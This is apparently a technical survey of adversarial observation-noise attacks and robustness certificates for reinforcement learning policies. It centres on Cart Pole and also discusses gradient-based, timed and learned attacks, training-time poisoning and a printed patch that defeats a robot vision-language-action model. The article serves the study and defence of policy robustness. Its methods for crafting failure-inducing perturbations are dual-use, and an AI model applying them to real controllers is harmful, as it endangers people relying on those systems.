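# Certified and empirical attacks on reinforcement learning policies: finding the smallest noise that causes failure

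## How much observation noise makes a policy fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The training produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that takes an observation of the world and returns an action. Such policies play video games, balance simulated robots and steer simulated aircraft. In many of them, a small error in the observation can change the action, and a run of wrong actions can end in a crash. Observation noise is an error that changes what the policy observes but not the true state of the world. To study how much noise a policy can tolerate, some researchers search for noise that makes it fail, and others prove that noise below a certain size cannot make it fail.

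*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot et al., 2017) tested trained policies on four Atari games and found that changing each pixel in every frame by at most a thousandth of the brightness scale often cut the score by half or more. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that, in Pong, noise computed from the network harmed performance at much lower levels than random noise did.

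The policies and attacks of that year are long out of date, but the weakness has persisted to varying degrees. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked policies from three standard training algorithms on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. Averaged over noise budgets from 0 to 0.05, the worst attack left one landing policy with 59% of its normal reward and another with 79%. The third landing policy performed too poorly without an attack for its figure to mean much. The highway policies kept about 97% or more. Training a policy to resist noise helps but has not eliminated the weakness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that leading robust Atari agents were still vulnerable to perturbations in certain directions.

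### The cart and the pole

The usual small example is Cart Pole, in which a policy must keep a hinged pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track at each step. The simulator's documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, lists the details. The state is four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. Without noise, the policy observes exactly these numbers. Each episode, or run, starts with all four close to zero and ends when the pole leans more than 12° from upright, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each step earns one point of reward.

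At every step the policy receives four numbers and returns a push, which the simulator uses to compute the next four numbers. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) identifies this feedback, called a closed loop, as the basic difficulty in analysing a network that controls something. If the cart goes the wrong way at step 3, it is in a different place at step 4, with the pole leaning further and less room to recover. Perturbations therefore compound along the run, whereas in ordinary classification mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast.

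In symbols, let x(t) be the true state at step t, π the policy, and h the rule by which the environment produces the next state from the present state and an action. With noise δ(t) on the observation, one step is

x(t+1) = h(x(t), π(x(t) + δ(t))).

The noise appears only inside π. The first argument of h is still the true state x(t), because the environment evolves from its true state, not the state the policy observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets up the problem this way. Observation noise therefore differs from a gust of wind or a pole heavier than the one used in training, both of which change h or the state itself.

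Observation noise can affect the world only by changing the policy's action. Suppose the pole in Cart Pole leans slightly to the right and the correct push is to the right. A misreading that makes the pole seem to lean left may produce a push to the left, which makes the lean worse. A smaller misreading that doesn't change the push has no effect on the next state. Cart Pole has two actions and no randomness after the start, so 15 steps from a given starting state allow at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different paths, even though the noise can take infinitely many values.

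For a policy that takes camera images as input, the noise is added to the image, so the policy receives f(x(t)) + δ(t), where f represents the camera. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

### Measuring the noise

Cart Pole's four readings come in different units, so before anyone can say how large an error is, the readings need a common scale. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, divide each error by the range of its variable: 4.8 units for position, 10 for each of the two velocities and 0.838 radians for the angle. Take the scaled noise vector

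δ = (0.01, 0, −0.02, 0.02).

The position reading is too high by 1% of its range, the cart's velocity is right, the angle is too low by 2% (about 1°) and the angular velocity is too high by 2%. A norm turns this vector into a single size, and there are three in common use:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs: 0.02.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector: √(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.03.
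- The L1 norm is the sum of the entries, ignoring signs: 0.05.

The choice of norm affects what an attacker can do. A limit on the L-infinity norm allows a small error in every reading at once, while a limit on the L1 norm allows the attacker to put the whole error into one reading. When Huang and colleagues attacked policies playing Pong, their perturbation under the L-infinity limit was too faint to see, but the best perturbation under the L1 limit added a fake ball lower on the screen than the real one.

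A norm measures the noise at one step of an episode. A noise budget, the largest noise an attacker may use, must also specify how to combine the noise across steps.

A per-step cap requires ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ ε at every step, and the attacker may use the full ε each time. This is the natural model of a sensor with a known maximum error. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead limits the total noise over the episode, √(Σ‖δ(t)‖²) ≤ B, so the attacker can add little noise at most steps and more at the steps that matter most. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) uses the same kind of limit for any p-norm with finite p ≥ 1.

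Other researchers limit the number of steps attacked. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) allow noise on at most Γ steps of an episode, arguing that an attacker who interferes less often is harder to detect. They point out that noise in Pong is wasted while the ball is far from the paddle. The size of the noise on each attacked step needs a separate limit.

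These budgets can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. Here are two invented noise sequences over five steps, with the L2 size of the noise at each step in percent:

| Noise at each step | Cap needed | Total needed | Steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 1.1, 0, 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.36 | 3 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 5 |

If both sequences make the pole fall, the lower one is the smaller attack under a per-step cap but the larger attack by either of the other measures. The smallest noise that causes failure therefore depends on how we measure the noise.

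### What counts as failure

Lin and colleagues built one attack to reduce the policy's reward and another to bring the system into a dangerous state. In Cart Pole the two goals nearly coincide, since the episode ends when the pole falls and the policy stops earning reward. They differ more in driving, where a car that keeps braking for no reason loses reward for slowness but hits nothing.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue for keeping safety separate from reward. Reward mixes safety with efficiency, but attacks are rare, and the concern during one is whether the car crashes, not whether it arrives late. This seems right for physical systems. Safety failures are also easier to define, because a trajectory either enters the set of unsafe states or does not. Defining failure by lost reward requires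 a threshold and, when outcomes are random, a way to average over them. Kumar and colleagues use the expected total reward, while Li and colleagues use a measure that also penalises variability. Reward is still the better measure for a task such as Pong, which has no meaningful unsafe states.

Unless qualified, "failure" means entering an unsafe state. For Cart Pole, the unsafe set U contains every state in which the pole leans more than 12° or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre.

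### The minimum failure noise

Fix a start x(0), a number of steps T (the horizon), a norm and an unsafe set U. The minimum failure noise is

ε* = min over δ(0), …, δ(T−1) of [ max over t of ‖δ(t)‖ ], such that x(t) is in U for some t ≤ T.

The inner maximum is the smallest per-step cap that allows a given noise sequence, and the outer minimum is the lowest such cap among all sequences that cause failure. ε* is 0 if the policy fails without noise, and infinite if no sequence of actions can reach U within T steps. Wu and colleagues instead define it as the highest cap under which no noise sequence reaches an unsafe state. Both definitions give the same threshold, though whether the policy is safe at exactly that threshold depends on how it breaks ties between actions.

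Krish and colleagues used an exact search over trajectories to test a trained Cart Pole policy from sampled starting states, looking 15 steps ahead. The most fragile start had the cart near the centre and the pole 2.7° from upright. Its ε* in the L-infinity norm was 1.6% of each variable's range, which allows simultaneous errors of up to 0.0134 radians (about 0.8°) in the angle, 0.077 units in the position and 0.16 in each velocity. Errors of that size, in the right order, can take the pole past 12°.

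The 1.6% applies only to that policy, in that simulator, with the four things in the definition held fixed. Another start has its own ε*, which may be much higher. A longer horizon can only lower ε* or leave it unchanged, because every noise sequence that causes failure within 15 steps also does so within 100. The horizon matters for Cart Pole because 15 steps are a small part of an episode. In OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of the simulator, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds of an episode that can run for 10 seconds. Krish and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound on what a longer search might find.

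Reducing the angle limit from 12° to 6° enlarges the unsafe set, which can also lower ε* but cannot raise it. For a vector of four readings, the L2 norm is between one and two times the L-infinity norm, so the two versions of ε* differ by at most a factor of two. Switching from a per-step cap to an episode total can make more of a difference. Any failing sequence has at least one step of size ε* or more, so its L2 total is at least ε*, and the sequence that attains ε* has a total of at most √T ε* over T steps. For 15 steps, the smallest total that causes failure therefore lies between ε* and about 3.9ε*.

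An engineer worried about natural sensor error can use ε* as a specification. If the sensors are guaranteed to err by less than ε*, their errors cannot cause the failure within the horizon, whatever their pattern. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of sensor error with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. As a forecast of the effect of ordinary noise, ε* is pessimistic, because it describes the worst sequence of errors and random errors seldom line up that way. The Pong experiments of Kos and Song show that it can take much more random noise to do the same harm.

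The worst case matters for deliberate spoofing, since an attacker who feeds false positions to a GPS receiver can choose the sequence. Then ε* is the smallest distortion the attacker needs to make the policy fail, and a defender can compare it with the smallest distortion that an alarm would catch. This assumes that the attacker has to keep the noise small, and some do not. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 cm square, placed in view of the camera, cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. A small L-infinity cap on pixel noise excludes this attack, because the patch makes large changes to a limited part of the image.

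## What a successful attack proves and what a certificate proves

A successful attack proves an upper bound on ε*. Suppose an attack on a Cart Pole policy finds a noise sequence that topples the pole without exceeding 2.0% at any step. Anyone can replay the sequence in the simulator and watch the pole fall, so ε* is at most 2.0%. It could be much lower, because the attack may have missed a sequence with smaller noise that also works.

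A robustness certificate is a proof about every noise sequence under some cap. If a certificate holds up to 1.2%, no sequence within 1.2% topples the pole, including all the sequences that nobody has tried. That is a lower bound. In symbols:

- Attack succeeds at a: some δ with max ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ a causes failure, so ε* ≤ a.
- Certificate holds at c: no δ with max ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ c causes failure, so ε* ≥ c.

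Every sequence within 1.2% is also within 2.0%. One failure at 2.0% therefore answers the question for all larger caps, and the certificate at 1.2% answers it for all smaller ones. At 1.5% the policy may or may not be safe. Further work might narrow the range like this:

| Result | What it proves | Range left for ε* |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds at 2.0% | Some noise of this size causes failure | 0 to 2.0% |
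| Certificate holds at 1.2% | No noise of this size causes failure | 1.2% to 2.0% |
| Attack fails at 1.5% | Nothing | 1.2% to 2.0% |
| Verifier cannot certify 1.6% | Nothing, unless the verifier is complete | 1.2% to 2.0% |
| Another attack succeeds at 1.7% | Some noise of this size causes failure | 1.2% to 1.7% |

The attack at 1.5% may have failed because the policy is safe there or because the search was poor, and we can't tell which from the result. A verifier, the program that produces certificates, can also give an inconclusive result. It must be sound, meaning that it never certifies something as safe that can fail. It need not be complete, and an incomplete verifier sometimes reports a possible failure where none exists, usually because it overestimates what the noise can do. Because the verifier did not certify the policy at 1.6%, we don't know whether the policy can fail there.

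If an attack succeeded at 1.0% in this example, it would mean that either the verifier has a bug or the two results used different norms, starts, horizons or simulators. Running attacks is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

A longer horizon can lower ε* but never raise it, so an upper bound for 15 steps also holds for 100, but a certificate for 15 steps does not cover step 16. Similarly, a successful attack from one starting state gives an upper bound on the minimum for any set containing that state, but a certificate for one starting state covers only that state.

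A certified minimum gives both an upper and a lower bound on the smallest noise that causes failure, and the two are almost equal. For the fragile Cart Pole starting state, where ε* is 1.6%, Krish and colleagues found a noise sequence that causes failure and proved that no smaller noise does, to within a tolerance of 0.01% of each variable's range. If they stopped their search early, they would still have a lower bound but no failing sequence.

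Earlier work applied this idea to networks that make a single decision. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to find the smallest change that makes an image classifier go wrong. Knowing this minimum made it possible to measure how close an existing attack came to it. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a strong attack needed changes within 12% of the minimum.

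### Why more trials do not make a certificate

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 episodes with fresh random noise within the cap, and the pole never falls. If each episode had probability p of failure, the chance of 10,000 episodes without a failure would be (1 − p)^10,000. This drops below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), which is about 0.0003. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate under this random noise is below about 0.03%.

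That conclusion is correct, but it is about how often random noise causes failure, while ε* depends on whether any noise sequence causes failure, however rare that sequence is.

The gap between the two can be enormous. A noise sequence is a point in a box with one dimension for each reading at each step. Two steps of Cart Pole, with four readings each, make a box of 8 dimensions. A failing region one tenth as wide as the box in every dimension fills 10⁻⁸ of it, about 30,000 times less than the 0.03% that the trials can rule out. The 10,000 trials have about one chance in 10,000 of hitting the region, and it would take about 300 million trials to have a 95% chance of hitting it. Over 15 steps the box has 60 dimensions, and a region one tenth as wide in each fills 10⁻⁶⁰ of it.

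Real failing regions need not be so compact. In Cart Pole, misreadings matter only through the pushes they cause, and many different misreadings cause the same push. Suppose failure requires one particular push at each of 15 steps, and random noise produces each of them half the time. The failing share is then 1 in 32,768. That makes failure much easier to find, but 10,000 random trials would still miss it about 74% of the time.

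Random trials are also least effective near the threshold ε*. Every failing sequence contains at least one step with noise of ε* or more. As the cap falls towards ε*, the share of the box taken up by such sequences shrinks towards zero, so the tester sees fewer failures at the caps where they would be most informative.

A well-designed attack searches much more efficiently than random sampling, but even a thousand failed searches don't prove that a policy is robust, because they could all miss the noise that causes failure. A certificate requires reasoning about whole regions of noise at once, for instance by bounding the network's outputs over all observations in a region.

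### A weakness that a million random steps missed

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, compared random simulation with a designed attack on the same policy. They trained a small network to balance the pole and analysed it in a linearised version of Cart Pole, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the push. The noise affected only the reading of the pole's angle and was capped at every step. They measured both the noise and the pole's true angle in units of 0.014°, the largest noise that an older method from control theory could certify.

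Over a million simulated steps of random noise capped at 5 units (0.07°), the lean had a standard deviation of 1.1 units and never exceeded 5.2. A designed attack lasting 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time, produced a lean of 31.4 units under the same cap.

The attack exploits the linear model. Apart from a remainder that comes from the nonlinear part of the network, the lean at step T is a weighted sum of all the earlier noise:

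lean(T) ≈ Σ c(T−t) δ(t),

where c(k) is the effect that one unit of noise has k steps later. To make the sum as large as possible under a cap ε, the attacker sets every δ(t) to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of c(T−t). Every term then pushes the lean the same way, and the total is ε Σ|c(k)|. Random noise often has the wrong sign, so most of its effects cancel. The designed sequence excites the resonance of the pole and its controller, much as well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. Because it ignores the nonlinear remainder, it isn't necessarily the worst sequence.

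A tester with only the simulation might have estimated a one-in-a-million chance of a lean above 5.2 units and called the policy safe below that level. Wang and colleagues warn against this inference. The estimate itself is also doubtful, because successive steps of a simulation are not independent trials. Still, a lean of 31.4 units is only 0.44°, far below the 12° at which an episode of Cart Pole ends, so the weakness is modest in absolute terms.

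They also computed certificates for the policy that hold for any number of steps. One guarantees that noise of up to 5.3 units never produces a lean of more than 50. Combined with the attack, it shows that the worst possible lean with noise capped at 5 units is between 31.4 and 50, or between 0.44° and 0.70°. The reasoning is the same as before, except that here the noise is fixed and the harm is unknown. The simulated maximum of 5.2 is far below that range. For caps below 1 unit, the attack and certificate results are so close that their curves overlap on the graph, but above that a gap opens.

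### A sound guarantee about random noise

Random trials can support a rigorous guarantee, but only about random noise. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for customers who buy a policy from a vendor and cannot inspect the network. The customer runs 10,000 independent episodes at each noise setting and counts the failures, which are episodes where the policy exceeds a safety limit or doesn't complete its task.

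The Clopper–Pearson formula turns the number of observed failures into an upper bound on the true failure rate. It extends the calculation for zero failures to any number, and it avoids the approximations that make some simpler formulas unsafe when failures are very rare. GS and colleagues correct for testing many settings, so all the bounds in a grid hold together with 90% confidence. They accept a policy at a given setting if the bound is at most 5%.

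In a test without added noise, one policy for a simulated four-legged robot had no safety failures in 10,000 episodes, which put an upper bound of 0.04% on its failure rate. Showing a looser bound takes far fewer episodes. For a single setting, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If there are five failures, the same conclusion takes 184 episodes.

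These bounds cover the noise distribution, starting states and simulator that the customer sampled. They don't cover an attacker who chooses the noise, and they put no lower bound on ε*.

*CORE-RL* includes tests with noise labelled "adversarial", but the results suggest that this noise is far from the worst case. One policy, which steers a simulated robot to a goal, failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 25% with uniform random noise on its observations at level 0.05. With the adversarial noise at level 0.06, it still failed in only 2.9%. If the two levels are on the same scale, the worst noise at 0.06 must do at least as much harm as random noise at 0.05, because an attacker could copy any sequence that the random noise produces. The policy passed the adversarial test with a bound of 3.3%, but that bound is valid only for this way of generating noise and is not evidence that the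 policy can withstand a better attack.

ε* is a pessimistic guide to ordinary sensor error, so a bound on the failure rate may be more useful to an engineer whose sensors have well-understood random errors. However, the reliability of that bound depends on how accurate the noise model is, and a faulty sensor can err in the same direction for a long time, which independent random noise almost never does.

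### Other meanings of "provable"

Several attacks have theorems or guarantees unrelated to ε*, the smallest noise that causes failure, although some of these attacks have names that suggest they find it.

For a fixed noise cap, theory shows that an optimal adversary exists, one that reduces the policy's reward as far as any noise within the cap can. Attackers approximate it by training a second network to choose the noise. Krish and colleagues tested such an attack, called "MDP Attack" after the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. The theorem applies only to the ideal adversary, and the trained network may be much weaker. Even the ideal adversary is optimal only for a given cap, so finding ε* would mean repeating the process at many caps. When the trained network causes a failure, its noise gives an upper bound on ε*, as with any other attack.

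*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attack on classifiers with a guaranteed minimum probability of success. The attacker first looks for a distribution of altered inputs where a random draw fools the classifier with at least a stated probability. The attacker then shrinks the alterations while keeping that guarantee, and finally draws the inputs to use. The attacker therefore knows the minimum chance of success before trying any particular input. The guarantee doesn't rule out a smaller successful alteration outside the distribution, so it gives no lower bound on the noise needed.

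The attack in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) is the furthest from ε*. It takes place during training, when the attacker makes the victim learn from false rules about how the environment behaves. The attacker chooses the disguise at random, because if it always disguised rule set A as B and B as A, a victim who knew the scheme could swap them back. In the paper's main example, two rule sets are equally likely to be true, and the attacker presents each of them half the time regardless of which is true. The victim's observations then contain no information about the true rules, even if the victim knows exactly how the attack works.

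"Invincible" therefore means that the victim cannot undo the attack. The theorem puts a floor under the victim's average loss:

loss ≥ g × P,

where P is the probability that the best possible guess about the true rules is wrong, and g is a minimum cost of following any policy other than the right one. It assumes that each rule set has its own best policy. In an example with three states, the loss came to about 44.3% of the value that the victim could have earned without the attack.

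That guarantee doesn't cover the attack's size, and the example shows that an invincible attack need not be the smallest. In a version with a budget, disguising one rule set uses 1.5 units of the attacker's budget and disguising the other uses 2. The half-and-half scheme therefore uses 0.875 units on average, but Lu and colleagues found that a budget of 0.711 was enough to cause the same maximum loss.

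### What attacks can do that certificates cannot

A certificate requires a verifier that can handle the network and a usable model of the environment. For many systems, one or both are missing. A customer who can access a vendor's policy only through an online service cannot run a verifier on the network's weights, but can still send the policy observations and look for failures.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked policies that control simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. Instead of adding noise to the victim's observations, they trained an opponent to move in ways that would lead the victim, which observes those movements, into bad actions. This attack has no noise cap and hence no ε*, but it shows that a search can find failures where verification is impractical. The verification methods available to them were practical only in simple environments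 with low-dimensional disturbances. Their method had no formal guarantee, but it worked on robots with many joints and needed no access to the victim's weights.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker won 86% of the games without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so a tester who tried only those would have thought the runner very robust. The attack took 20 million training steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

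A failure found by an attack is easy to check because a replay shows whether the policy fails, so nobody needs to trust or understand the attacker's algorithm. A certificate requires more trust, both that the verifier's software is correct and that the model of the environment matches the system people will use. One reproducible failure within the noise a policy is supposed to tolerate is enough to reject that policy, and an attack may find one years before any verifier can handle the system.

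Surviving an attack is much weaker grounds for accepting a policy. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, and the runner could then withstand that blocker. But when they ran the attack again, it produced a new blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically getting in its way.

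## Finding a failure with heuristic attacks

To make a policy fail, an attacker must find which wrong actions lead to failure and what noise will make the policy take them. Most attacks handle these two problems separately. They usually use projected gradient descent to search for noise that changes the policy's action at a single step.

### Changing one action by following the gradient

Suppose the policy's network gives each action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. In a Cart Pole state where the policy pushes right, define the margin

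m(δ) = (score of left at x + δ) − (score of right at x + δ).

The margin is negative without noise, and any δ that makes it positive changes the push. An attacker with a cap of ε tries to maximise m(δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The attacker starts from zero noise, or from a random point within the cap, and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇m(δ)), −ε, ε).

The gradient ∇m describes how fast the margin rises as each reading increases. Taking its sign moves every reading by the same amount α in the direction that raises the margin. It makes sense to use the full α on every reading because an L-infinity cap limits each reading separately. The clip is the projection, which moves any reading that has gone beyond the cap back to it. The step goes uphill here, and the word "descent" comes from writing the same problem as minimising a loss. Huang and colleagues used a single step of this kind in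 2017. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 steps of 0.05ε, five more than are needed to move the noise on a reading from zero to the cap.

The procedure can stop at a local optimum, a point where every small move lowers the margin although a better point exists further away. Here is an invented example with noise on one reading, in percent of its range:

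| Noise | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The margin is linear between these points. With a cap of 1%, an attack that starts at zero climbs to +0.4% and stays around there without changing the push, although going slightly past −0.6% would have changed it. Random starting points help because those below −0.2%, which make up 40% of the range, lead to success. Five random starts therefore succeed at least once about 92% of the time. With a real network, nobody knows these odds in advance.

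Even the successful runs don't find the smallest noise. They end at −1.0% because the attack maximizes the margin within the cap, and the margin is highest there.

An attacker who can query a policy but not read its weights can't compute the gradient directly. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, used a genetic algorithm instead, which keeps and recombines the best of many trial perturbations. They also argued for using the margin as the objective, rather than the distance between the action probabilities with and without noise, which some attacks had maximised. Suppose a policy always takes its most likely action, and gives right a probability of 0.6 and left 0.4. Noise that raises right to 0.99 changes the probabilities much more than noise that lowers it to 0.45, but only the second changes the action. Using the margin, Qu and colleagues substantially reduced the scores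 of four Breakout policies by altering one pixel per frame.

Changing a victim's action does not always make it fail, and can even help it. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) describe a small grid world where the best and worst routes both go right at the same cell. An attacker who changes the victim's action at every step diverts it from the worst outcome. An attacker therefore needs a way to choose when to interfere and which action to cause. Researchers later tried three such designs on the Cart Pole start with a known ε*, and only the last one described below came close to ε*.

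### The strategically timed attack

Lin and colleagues began with the full problem. Let b(t) be 1 if the attacker adds noise at step t and 0 otherwise. Over an episode of L steps, the attacker wants to

minimise R(s(1) + b(1)δ(1), …, s(L) + b(L)δ(L)), with Σ b(t) ≤ Γ,

where R is the victim's expected total reward. There are 2^L possible schedules before the limit Γ, and each observation depends on everything that happened earlier. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the full problem with a rule of thumb. They measured how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

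c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

with both taken over the actions a, and attacked only when c(s) reached a threshold β. The idea is that a well-trained policy has a strong preference when the choice matters, as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. At those steps, a gradient-based optimiser designed by Carlini and Wagner looks for noise that makes the policy take its least preferred action. In five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

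The attacker needs the network's weights and its action probabilities, but no model of the environment. The method doesn't apply to policies with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, because these policies don't have a short list of probabilities to compare.

A policy's strong preference for one action is an unreliable sign of danger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the attack on a simulated racing car. It tended to attack on a straight stretch, where the policy had a strong preference because driving well there earns a lot of reward. The car was easier to crash near the next corner. The attack had to target about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode.

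Under a per-step cap, the rule has a more basic flaw: it attacks the steps where changing the action usually takes the most noise. With two actions, c is the difference between their probabilities, so a threshold of 0.9 restricts the attack to steps where the policy is at least 95% sure. A per-step cap doesn't limit how many steps are attacked, so the sequence that attains ε* may instead make many changes while the policy is nearly undecided. Lin and colleagues were trying to reduce the number of attacked steps rather than the noise needed at each one.

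### The critical point attack

Sun and colleagues wanted to attack even fewer steps by predicting the consequences. They first trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, using about 20 million frames. At each step of an episode, their attack then works as follows:

1. Predict the state M steps ahead if nobody interferes.
2. List every possible sequence of N actions, where N is at most M.
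3. For each sequence, predict the state M steps ahead if the attacker forces those N actions and the policy chooses the rest.
4. Compute the change in danger, D = |T(s′) − T(s)|, where s′ is the state predicted with the attack, s is the state predicted without it, and T is a measure of danger.
5. If D exceeds a threshold, add noise that causes those actions. Otherwise wait for the next step.

For the racing car, T was the distance from the centre of the road, with N = 1, M = 3 and 200 possible steering angles. One attacked step was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. In a test on that task, the method was right about 81.5% of the critical moments. In Pong and Breakout, two attacked steps did as much damage as the strategically timed attack did in six and five steps, respectively.

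The attacker needs the policy's weights, plenty of data from the environment and enough knowledge of the task to design T. When Sun and colleagues tried using the reward for T, their reward predictions became less accurate further ahead. The formula for D also takes the absolute value, so an attack that moves the car from the edge of the road to the centre scores as highly as one that does the reverse.

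This attack can miss one that needs less noise because it chooses the actions before the noise. Suppose the pole would topple after two wrong pushes that need 12% noise, or after six others that need only 2%. With N = 2, the attack can find only the first plan. Raising N quickly increases the computation, since three steps with 200 steering angles give 8 million sequences. Even if the attack considered both plans, nothing in D would favour the one with less noise.

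The same paper has a second attack that doesn't need T. It trains a network to choose when to attack and which action to cause. This attack needed to attack three steps in the two Atari games and between one and five in four simulated control tasks. A separate optimiser still produced the noise.

### The learned adversary

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network to choose the noise directly. Their method is based on a theorem about the ideal attacker.

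Keep the victim's policy π fixed. To the attacker, the victim is then just another part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

- The state is the true state s.
- The attacker's action is a false observation ŝ, chosen from the set B(s) of observations within the cap.
- The next state is s′ with probability Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the victim's actions a, where p describes the environment.
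- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

Under mild conditions, every Markov decision process has an optimal policy. Here that policy is an optimal adversary. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues also gave an equation for the victim's expected reward V under such an adversary:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The sums run over a and s′, R is the reward for one step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. We can compute V by starting with any guess and repeatedly putting it into the right-hand side of the equation to get the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9 and the first guess is wrong by 100, the error is below 1 after 44 rounds.

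In a small grid world, the optimal adversary can be computed exactly. Zhang and colleagues used no neural network to compute a policy that reaches its goal, then found the optimal adversary for it. The adversary shifted the observed position by one cell, which made the agent repeatedly walk into a trap. The policy's weakness therefore didn't come from errors in a network.

The theorem assumes that the victim has no memory and doesn't learn during the attack. It also assumes a separate cap on the noise at each step. If the cap applied to the total noise instead, the attacker would have to include the remaining budget in the state.

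Cart Pole has infinitely many states, and each has infinitely many false observations within the cap, so it is impossible to fill in a table of V or check every ŝ. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a network that takes the true state and outputs a perturbation, which they clipped to the cap. They trained it on trial episodes with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize the victim's lost reward.

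Training a network to act as the adversary doesn't guarantee an optimal attack. The network may be unable to represent the optimal adversary, training may stop at a local optimum as projected gradient descent does, and the training episodes may never include the rare sequence that does the most harm. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for this reason.

Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack from the 2020 paper, trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and uses these estimates to guide the noise. The table gives the average reward of ordinary policies for four simulated robots.

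| Task | Cap | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The negative rewards mean that Ant and HalfCheetah moved backwards. Robust Sarsa mostly just stopped them, so anyone who tested only that attack would have underestimated the possible harm.

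The paper's appendix shows that trained adversaries can fall short of the optimum. For each victim, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the most harmful. If training reliably found the optimum, one would have been enough. In five of the 28 combinations of task and victim, Robust Sarsa did more harm than the best learned adversary. An optimal adversary would do at least as much harm as any other attack under the same cap. However, each result used 50 episodes, so some of the five differences could be due to chance.

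The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but must run the victim many times and observe the true state and the reward. Images make the task harder because the adversary has to output a value for every pixel. Qiaoben and colleagues point out that Atari observations have more than 6,000 dimensions.

A learned adversary may miss a smaller attack for two reasons. Its reward doesn't increase when it uses less noise than the cap allows. Near ε*, it can also get too little feedback to improve. In a 15-step episode of Cart Pole, the victim earns 15 points whether the pole ends nearly upright or almost at the limit. If almost no noise sequence within the cap makes the pole fall, nearly every training episode gets the same score, and the network has almost nothing to learn from.

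### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

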